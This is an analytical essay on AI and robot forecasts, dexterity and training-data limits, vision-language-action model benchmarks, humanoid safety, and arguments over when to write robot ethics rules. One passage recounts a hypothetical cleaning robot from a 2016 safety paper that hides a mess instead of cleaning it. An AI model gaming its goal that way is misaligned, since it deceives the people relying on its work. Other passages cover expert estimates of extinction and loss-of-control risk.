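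Other panels have reported higher odds, but for different events or from less representative groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, which made the videos, admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

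The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%. Others thought the evidence for such a disaster was very weak, and some refused to give a number because they thought nobody knows enough to estimate the risk.

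The surveys also give some idea of whether researchers who expect a long wait want to put off safety work. In the 2023 survey, 70% thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, rising to 72% in December 2024. More than half of the 2023 respondents considered the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals very important or among the most important in the field. But 31% said it was more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems in AI, and 30% said it was less valuable.

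They also disagreed about slowing down. In December 2024, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% said slower progress would. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A shift would not be surprising after the summer of 2026, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

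### Laundry, LEGO and running

AI Impacts has also asked about individual tasks, some of which require a robot. Researchers can compare these forecasts with what has happened since, which they can't yet do for forecasts of AGI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get a machine to do it. The forecasts are hard to score because a laboratory may be able to do something it has never tried.

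In 2016 the respondents gave a robot an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by about 2022. That forecast was too early. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence attracted attention with a robot that could empty a dryer and fold the clothes, but it worked much more slowly than a person. A well-funded laboratory might now be able to build a robot that matches the employee, but could not have done so in 2022.

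The respondents also expected that by about 2024 a robot with general-purpose hardware would be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions. In 2025, laboratory robots were building small brick structures. Assembling a boxed set is harder, because it requires finding a tiny piece among hundreds, turning it the right way up and pressing it into place without breaking what is already built.

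The 2016 respondents gave a two-legged robot an even chance of beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets by about 2028. That still looked optimistic in April 2025, when Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoids alongside one for people. Only six of the 21 robots finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, while the fastest man took just over an hour.

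A year later, a humanoid made by the phone company Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, the Associated Press reported. This was more than six minutes faster than the human world record. Its average pace would cover 5 kilometres in

(5 ÷ 21.1) × 50.4 minutes ≈ 11.9 minutes,

and the human record for 5 kilometres on the road is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The robot did not race the fastest human runners over that distance, and it ran on a prepared course, separated from the people. But AI Impacts asked about feasibility, and by that standard robots probably reached the milestone about two years early.

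In the 2023 survey, respondents still gave all three tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Their forecast for the race was about three and a half years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but their forecasts for laundry and LEGO had hardly changed. They were right to treat running differently from tasks that depend on hands, though robots ran well sooner than they expected.

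### Forecasts that were too late and forecasts that were too early

Researchers most overestimated how long AI would take to do intellectual work. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The result is self-reported, and the model used a large amount of computing time. Even so, the forecast was about 25 years too late.

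Professional forecasters did no better at this kind of question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 8.6% among the experts and 2.3% among the superforecasters. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, but together with the Putnam forecast it suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics.

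Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have also moved their date for high-level machine intelligence earlier every time, by one year in 2022, 13 in 2023 and five in 2024. Good forecasters should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they would already have allowed for any progress they expected. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but the biggest came just after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that researchers were reacting to a product they had not expected.

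Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their forecast for the automation of AI researchers about 22 years closer, but their forecast for truck drivers did not change noticeably. They still expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and to carry out and write up a good machine-learning study in 19. That order looks doubtful in 2026, when AI agents complete research tasks that take experts hours or days.

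Forecasts about robots in daily life have more often been too early than too late. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. A South Korean ministry hoped to see a robot in every household by 2020. Many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner by then, but not all did, and none had a machine with the "strong intelligence" that the ministry's spokesman had expected.

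The ministry was too hopeful about robots, but the enthusiasts who in 2007 put "proper artificial intelligence" at least 50 years away may have been too cautious. They expected it no earlier than 2057, which is 15 years too late if the latest survey's estimate of 2042 is roughly right.

Brooks's yearly scorecard fits this pattern, because he has done better on products than on research. In 2018 he predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help old people with a range of needs, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He often predicts that something will not happen before a certain date, which helps his score. Such a prediction fails only if the thing happens earlier, so a pessimist in a slow field can score well without knowing when anything will happen. Still, Brooks was right to doubt the bolder promises that many people were making about robots in 2018.

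The same research community has repeatedly expected progress in intellectual work to come later than it did, so the surveys are weaker evidence that AGI is far off than they seem. The record does support sceptics who say that household humanoids are far off, though the Beijing half-marathon shows that robots can also advance faster than forecast.

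## Whether the robot's body is what holds it back

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry decades before a program could match the best students in the Putnam contest. They seem to have had the order backwards. This kind of mistake reflects a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up the pieces is harder than choosing moves that beat a grandmaster.

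Moravec thought evolution explained it. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain responsible so well that we don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so on his view we are still bad at it, and algebra feels harder than catching a ball.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says that nobody has ever tested it, and that it looks true only because researchers ignore most tasks. They aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He also warns that the paradox gives "false comfort" about robots. Computer vision was once a standard example of something machines could not do, until deep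 learning transformed it.

Narayanan is right that the paradox is not a law, and Moravec's list has become shorter since 1988. Machines can now recognise objects, and a humanoid has run a half-marathon faster than any person. Robots still lack dexterity, the skill of handling varied objects with hands or grippers. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that humanoids can do backflips but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

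According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia believe humanoids could perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years. Most roboticists seem to disagree. At a conference debate in 2026, about 80% of the 3,000 people present voted against the idea that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Their reasons are mainly about touch, data and reliability.

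### Touch

Brooks bases much of his case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) on two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

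A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

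Two of the best-known humanoid companies, Figure and Tesla, plan to teach their robots by showing them videos of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wear a helmet and backpack with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. The videos show where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press.

The companies have a good precedent in speech recognition, image recognition and language processing, which machine learning transformed once researchers gave it enough data and stopped writing the rules by hand. Brooks replies that in all three fields engineers already knew how to capture the right data. Speech recognition software, for example, usually receives sound that other software has cut into short frames and separated into frequencies. Engineers developed these methods for telephone networks, where they had to work out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a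 comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks therefore thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

The match videos are weaker evidence than they look. The woman had spent her life learning to use her hands with touch and suddenly lost it, so she had no time to learn another method, yet she still lit the match. A reader of the essay pointed out that another woman, born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object by feel.

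Another reader noted that sceptics had once said no machine could learn language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text. Brooks admits in the essay that the success of language models astonished him. Enough video might similarly compensate for missing touch, although language models learned from text, which is also what they had to produce, while a video of someone opening a jar doesn't contain the grip force a robot has to produce.

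In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) concludes that seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, do not reliably use an object's physical properties to adapt those movements. Xu tested how well simple statistical methods could recover an object's properties from the activity inside each network. Mass, friction and fragility were harder to recover than category, material or even price. A robot with this weakness might recognise an egg and still grip it hard enough to break it.

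Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone will want them once humanoids arrive. But Cosima du Pasquier, co-founder of a company that develops touch sensing for robots, also said at a humanoid conference in California that the field still had many serious scientific problems to solve, according to 24 Chasa.

Touch is not a permanent barrier, however. Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, sensors record what they touch, and the wearer feels some of the force on the joints. Brooks considers this a step towards collecting the right data. If devices like it become cheap, the difficulty will be using them to collect enough data.

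### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg tries to estimate how much data robots are missing. He starts with the text and images that companies use to train large vision-language models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. As a rough check, someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time, a plausible size for such a collection.

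A robot needs a different sort of data, which combines video with the commands that moved the robot's motors. The internet contains almost none. People mostly produce it by teleoperation, in which a human steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, over and over again. The largest collection Goldberg knew of contained about one year of such data, and many people and robots working together had gathered it in less than a year. At that rate,

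100,000 years of data ÷ about 1 year of data gathered per year ≈ 100,000 years.

This is a measure of the gap more than a forecast, because the rate of data collection won't stay the same. If 10,000 robots recorded useful work around the clock, they would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. Several other assumptions could also be wrong. One is that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of robot movement. Another is that a robot needs as much experience to become generally useful as a chatbot needs text. A third is that the robot starts from nothing, although engineers can give it a model that has already learned from the web what a towel is.

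The calculation may be too optimistic because it counts only the hours of data, not their variety. Text on the internet covers almost every subject, while 10,000 robots that all weld the same car door would produce 10,000 years of nearly identical data each year. Goldberg says this repetition is one reason factories save little of what their robots record.

He does not think general-purpose robots are impossible. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce them, and his doubt is about when.

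### Small errors multiply

A household job is a long chain of smaller actions. To make breakfast, a robot has to open the fridge, find the eggs, take one out without crushing it, close the fridge, and so on. Suppose the job has 100 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time. If a single failure ruins the job and the failures are independent of each other, its chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

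If it completes each step 99.9% of the time, its chance is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

An improvement too small to notice in a video of one step therefore turns a robot that usually fails to make breakfast into one that usually succeeds. Even a robot that succeeded 90% of the time would ruin breakfast about three times a month.

People also make mistakes in the kitchen, but they notice and correct them. A robot could do the same, and if it corrected nine out of ten of its errors, 99% reliability per step would be as good as 99.9%. So recovering from errors may matter more than further gains in precision.

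A robot can recover from a mistake only if it detects the mistake and the damage is reversible. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report on how well OpenAI's language model can control robots, describes simulated tests in which the model often recovered from failed actions. But in one test, the model tried to hang a mug on a peg and concluded that it had succeeded because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, though the mug ended up on the table. In another, a cup tipped over while the robot was filling it. The robot stood the cup up again and went on pouring, but could not put the spilled liquid back.

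### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers use vision-language-action models (VLAs) partly to get around the shortage of robot data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by the company Physical Intelligence.

Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from the web to connect pictures with words. It may therefore recognize a drying rack on a kitchen counter even if no robot in the training data has ever used one. Engineers then train the model on demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the movement at each moment. Training makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movement when given the same images and instruction. With enough examples, it also produces suitable movements in situations that differ somewhat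 from those in the demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, so it added recordings from other kinds of robots and from laboratory tasks, along with image captions and questions about pictures. These other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training. In the second stage, the company focused on household work and added a component that starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth series of movements.

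When the robot is working, the model makes one prediction and then uses it to make another:

P(subtask, movements | images, instruction) = P(subtask | images, instruction) × P(movements | images, subtask)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Images" here includes the positions of the robot's joints. If the instruction is "clean the kitchen", the model might first choose the subtask "pick up the plate". It then works out a short series of movements from the images and that subtask, without using the original instruction. The robot carries out the movements, takes new images and repeats the process. The model receives no touch data, so it has to judge its grip from the camera images and joint positions.

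### What robots managed in 2025 and 2026

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. Its robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, including putting dishes in the sink, hanging up towels and making beds. Black and colleagues say that earlier robots of this sort had mostly done tasks of less than a minute in new places, often with low success rates. This is an advance, and it shows that 400 hours of the right recordings can achieve much more than Goldberg's calculation implies. But the company was testing its own product. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) have since presented a successor in *π0.7*.

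*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test. Most of the researchers work at universities in Singapore, the United States and Britain. From September 17 to October 28, 2026, they tested five VLAs and three language models on four kinds of robot. Paid operators at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were there. Two systems then attempted each task on the same robot, one after the other, and the operator did not know which was which. In separate tests, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times.

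Some of the team's members work at the Allen Institute for AI, which developed one of the VLAs, MolmoAct2. But a bias in favour of that model would hardly explain why all the VLAs did badly.

The report on GPT-6 Astra also covers experiments with real robots. A group calling itself the Joint Research Team published it through SenseNova, an AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. The team gave the model no demonstrations, only written information about each robot and sometimes hints about the task.

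| Task | Preparation | Attempts | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks that operators made up at 124 sites | No practice on the task | 5,699 paired comparisons | No system above 13% in any of six categories | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Five tasks with one research-grade arm, such as closing a laptop (π0.5) | 100 demonstrations per task | 25 per task | 84% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Five tasks with two arms, such as sweeping with a dustpan and brush (π0.5) | 100 demonstrations per task | 25 per task | 93.6% | Nguyen and colleagues |
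| Five tasks with a humanoid (all the VLAs tested) | 100 demonstrations per task | 25 per task for each model | 0% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects (GPT-6 Astra) | Written information only | 18 | 17 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Folding cloth with one arm (GPT-6 Astra) | Written information only | 4 | 2 | Same |
| Inserting a plug (GPT-6 Astra) | Written information only | 11 | 0 | Same |
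| Finding things with a wheeled robot (GPT-6 Astra) | Written information only | 23 | 9 | Same |

Practice makes a large difference. π0.5 reached 84% and 93.6% on tasks it had trained for, but it was among the systems that never exceeded 13% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the operators' tasks were much harder. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on those rated 9 or 10. Even 30.7% on easy tasks is far too low for a household robot, because its owner won't demonstrate each new chore 100 times.

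Training on a task did not guarantee success either. One VLA opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker pen in a holder, while another put the pen in the holder 22 times but never opened the drawer. MolmoAct2 got a laptop at least almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven.

The humanoid's failures came from its software rather than its body. Before the trials, people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered the same humanoid through each task by remote control and recorded 100 good demonstrations, so its motors, cameras and grippers were capable of all five tasks. This doesn't refute Brooks, because a simple gripper can do those tasks, and no operator could have made the humanoid's grippers tie a shoelace. But for many simple jobs, the main limit is currently control, and better software could remove it without any change to the hands.

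A remote-controlled demonstration is good evidence of what a robot's body can do, but it is no evidence of the robot's intelligence, because a person is making the decisions. Viewers often can't tell whether a robot is being remote-controlled, so a company that shows a humanoid loading a dishwasher should say whether a person was steering it, how many attempts it made, and whether it had practised in that kitchen.

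GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, did surprisingly well. It is a general-purpose language model that was not trained for any of the eight robots it controlled, yet it picked up and placed rigid objects almost every time. It also used a two-armed robot to put a flower in a vase. The camera on the arm holding the flower had no view of the vase, so the model moved the other arm until that arm's camera did, and then put the flower in. Human operators rarely demonstrate moving an arm to get a view, because they can look at the vase themselves.

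Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they compared language models directly with VLAs. The language model made more progress in 394 of 901 comparisons, the VLA made more in 265, and they tied in the rest. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the VLAs on average, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

Speed is a serious weakness. When controlling the humanoid, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of the time working out what to do, and one attempt to pick up and drop an object took over an hour. A robot this slow can't catch a falling toddler. There were also few real attempts. A model that could insert a plug a fifth of the time would still fail all 11 attempts about one time in 12.

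### Ways around the data gap

Robots can train in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots practise at once and nothing breaks, so optimists don't have to wait for people to steer robots for 100,000 years. Goldberg agrees that this works well for flying, walking and backflips. It works much worse for hands, because the outcome of a grasp depends on slight deformations and on friction between surfaces that look smooth but are not. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. These difficulties probably explain much of why robot legs have advanced faster than robot hands.

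The report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can succeed far more often in simulation than on real robots. With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, the model scored more than 95% on some sets of simulated tasks and 87.3% on one that tests robot hands. Real robots can't retry as often. In the physical tests, contact with the table triggered emergency stops, motors overheated, and the joints of a robot hand stalled after repeated attempts to grip something. The exception was rigid objects, which the model handled about as well in reality as in simulation.

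Human video is plentiful, but Goldberg doubts that it can fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would cover only about a third of the gap even if every minute showed somebody using their hands. Software also has to reconstruct precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and Goldberg does not expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. Figure and Tesla are betting that he is wrong. The success of π0.5 gives them some support, because it shows that robots can benefit from web data. But that data consisted of things like captions and questions about pictures, which help a robot recognise a jar but don't teach it how to open one.

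Goldberg favours collecting data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data. The company uses the data to improve the machines, and has also used it to help teach them to stack parcels, a very different skill. Waymo's driverless taxis collect data in a similar way. Both companies combine machine learning with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as geometric methods for planning a movement, because customers won't put up with an unreliable robot while it learns.

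These are a company's own figures, but they give a useful idea of how reliable robots can be. Twenty-two years divided by 100 million parcels is about seven seconds per parcel, or roughly 500 an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. If that means three, they succeed about 99.4% of the time. This is good enough in a warehouse, because a person can pick up the dropped parcel and the next one is unaffected. But if a job had 100 steps and one failure ruined it, a robot with that success rate at each step would have only about a 55% chance of finishing.

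Combining methods may work better than using any one alone. In one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 16%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the two together succeeded 26% of the time, and 54% once GPT-6 Astra had also studied demonstrations. Another approach, which Goldberg mentions in Nautilus, is to have AI systems write code that controls the robot. If AI research becomes largely automated, work on these methods could speed up a lot, though someone would still have to test the results on real robots.

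A few results would help settle the dispute. Brooks would have to concede if a humanoid trained only on ordinary video could light matches and button shirts as quickly as a person. A good direct test would be to train two otherwise identical robots on the same tasks, one with touch data and one without. If the robot without touch data did just as well across a wide range of tasks, touch would matter less than he thinks. Goldberg's argument would be much weaker if a robot trained on a few thousand hours of data could complete 90% of long household jobs in homes chosen by independent testers.

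Optimists should change their minds if robot fleets collect 100 times as much varied data and the robots still fail most unfamiliar tasks. They should also worry if π0.7 and later models keep scoring zero on the humanoid tasks, since people have already shown that the robot is physically able to do them. The evidence now favours sceptics on capable household humanoids, but the tests are too recent to show how fast scores are rising.

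### Clumsy robots can still hurt people

Poor dexterity delays robots that can cook dinner and help an old man out of bed, but it doesn't stop a strong, mobile robot from injuring him. In Hubei, for example, a humanoid kicked out a girl's teeth.

Brooks is very sceptical about humanoids' hands, but he advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking. People have springy tendons that store energy from each step, while most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to keep their balance. When a humanoid stumbles, its motors add energy to steady it. If it still falls, that energy can swing its metal legs into anyone nearby.

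Small humanoids can give a false impression of how safe larger ones are. Doubling a robot's height without changing its proportions also doubles its width and depth, which makes it eight times as heavy. Its centre of mass also has twice as far to fall, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. If a 70 kg humanoid releases about 620 joules when it falls over, a half-size copy would weigh about 9 kg and release about 39 joules.

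Bad control can make a robot more dangerous as well as less useful. Nguyen and colleagues had to stop two series of trials for safety reasons, one after a single attempt to use a drawer. An operator held an emergency stop throughout the physical tests of GPT-6 Astra. A robot that can't judge how fragile an object is may also be unable to judge how fragile a person's wrist is.

Clumsiness does offer some protection, because few families will buy a humanoid that can't do the housework, so fewer people will be near one when it falls. But Goldberg expects some people to buy humanoids as novelties, and he thinks one might be able to work as a night watchman, since the job is mostly walking around. A robot that patrols a shopping centre could go on sale long before one that can tie a child's shoes, and it could hurt someone just as badly by falling on them.

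## Whether a distant date makes ethics guidelines less urgent

Suppose the sceptics are right, and no intelligent robot will share a kitchen with people for several decades. Some people conclude that ethics guidelines for such robots can wait. A distant date can't support that conclusion alone, since people save for a retirement 40 years away. The argument needs other premises, and in full it goes roughly like this:

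1. Intelligent robots able to do serious harm are decades away, or further.
2. Guidelines written now would fit those robots badly, or would take effort away from harm that machines already do.
3. People will notice such robots coming in time to write better guidelines.
4. So the guidelines can wait.

Sceptics tend to argue that intelligent machines are far off and that writing guidelines now would be wasted effort, but they assume without argument that people will notice in time if this changes. Even if all three claims are true, they make only the rules that presuppose an intelligent machine less urgent. People can decide whether a factory robot needs a fence without knowing when AGI will arrive.

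### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of this argument in 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might be living on Mars and dying from pollution there, and somebody might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

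Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he didn't know which. His comparison depends at least as much on his claim that he had no idea how to work on the problem productively, because a distant problem can deserve attention if somebody knows where to start.

Ng repeated the comparison for years, pointing out in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that people "haven't even landed on the planet yet". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng expected advanced robots to put people out of work. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that the hype about evil AI was hiding this much more serious issue. Ng therefore still wanted people to worry about AI's effects on society, but to focus on jobs. When he called the work unproductive, he was explaining his own choice of research, not advising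 a government about a charter.

Ng's evidence that human-level AI is far off looks weaker now. Translation programs in 2015 had been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people. Ng inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right, but new algorithms don't have to take centuries to develop. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and those models translate very well.

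A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion about "unfriendly" AI, objected to Ng's comparison with crowding on an uninhabited planet. It would be absurd to work on that problem now, the commenter argued, because several other things have to happen first. Engineers can study how to control intelligent machines much earlier, because weaker machines fail in similar ways.

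A year after Ng's interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, illustrated safety problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its only goal is to remove dirt. It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. Researchers could begin work on these problems with the software of 2016, so Ng's claim that there was nothing productive to do was already weak as a claim about research. It is stronger as a claim about guidelines, because a bad rule may bind people for years, whereas a researcher can drop an idea that fails.

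Others have applied the comparison to machines it doesn't fit. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. As an example of someone less concerned, it quotes Ng's remark about killer robots and Mars, along with his assurance that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But a weapon can select a target without human-level intelligence, as warship guns do, so even if Ng is right about superintelligence, that is no reason to delay rules for weapons.

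Yann LeCun took a milder position, according to a summary in the same forum discussion. He agreed that human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, but thought people should discuss them and not act yet, partly because the public already overestimated the risk. His advice might permit drafting a non-binding charter, since that is mostly talk, but it counts against binding law.

### A message from the aliens

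Time's article *Stuart Russell* retells a comparison that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A superior alien civilisation e-mails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The joke works because nobody would think 50 years too long to prepare for something so important. How soon people should start preparing depends on the date, how much is at stake and how long the preparation takes. Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars leaves out the stakes and the preparation time. Residents of a town on Mars could presumably deal with crowding when it happened, but people who lost control of a machine might not get a second chance.

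Russell's comparison is also weak, because it assumes much of what Ng denies. The aliens promise to come and give a date, but nobody has such a promise about intelligent robots. If the aliens had said only that they might arrive within the next thousand years, the automatic reply would look fairly sensible.

Robots also differ from the aliens because people can decide to build them differently or not at all. This makes the situation less alarming than an invasion, but it also gives people more useful work to do beforehand. And engineers learn something about the next robot from each one they build, whereas humanity would learn nothing more about the aliens until they landed. A sceptic can reasonably say that rules written in 20 years will be better because the people writing them will know more.

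### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a problem with this sort of waiting, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, planners laid out American cities for the car, and a government that now wants fewer cars has to deal with the distance between people's homes and their jobs.

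The difficulty of predicting how robots will work supports the sceptics. In 2007 South Korea's ministry wanted ethical standards that programmers could put into robots, which made sense if programmers were going to write out a robot's behaviour. But a vision-language-action model contains no list of instructions to which a programmer could add ethical rules. A detailed standard from 2007 would probably have applied to a kind of robot that companies were about to stop building.

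An even better example is a rule requiring every robot to have an emergency button that cuts the power. A regulator thinking of factory arms might sensibly have written such a rule, but a humanoid that loses power could fall over and injure someone.

One reason not to wait is that technology becomes harder to change once it is widely used. A company that has built 500 humanoids can give the next model different legs, but one that has sold five million has factories, suppliers and repair shops set up for the old legs, and customers who need the robots' help to get out of bed. Software can become hard to change too. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates more of society. Taking that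 power back becomes harder as people lose the skills and staff to do the work themselves.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting could resolve the dilemma, so he preferred decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. For robots, this favours rules that specify a result rather than a mechanism. The rule "The robot must come to rest without hurting anyone" applies to both an arm and a humanoid, and lets engineers choose the method. It also favours rules with a fixed date for review, so that nobody has to win a political fight to reopen them.

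### Whether anyone will notice in time

Waiting also makes sense only if somebody can recognise the moment to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an October 2017 essay that there would be no such moment for artificial general intelligence.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. He thought this was because people are afraid of looking foolish. *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes his observation that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is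 embarrassed to go.

Yudkowsky thought there would be no agreed signal that it was time to act on AGI. He wrote that even the scientists closest to an invention often believe it is decades away when it is five years away, a line that readers discussed in the MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew in 1903. If Yudkowsky is right, people must either act without a signal or wait "until it's too late to help much", as a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) puts it.

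One MetaFilter reader replied that AI has had the opposite problem, with people predicting it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's choice of examples, since Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast was as wrong as Wright's, in the other direction. But if experts make large errors in both directions, their view that AGI is far off is weak evidence that it is safe to wait.

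Events since 2017 have mostly supported Yudkowsky's view of warning signs. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has since managed them, and there is still no agreement that AGI is imminent. Etzioni's canaries have the same problem, since driverless taxis now exist and people still disagree. His plan also requires ample time between the death of the canaries and the arrival of AGI, as a reader points out in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, and nobody knows how long that interval will be.

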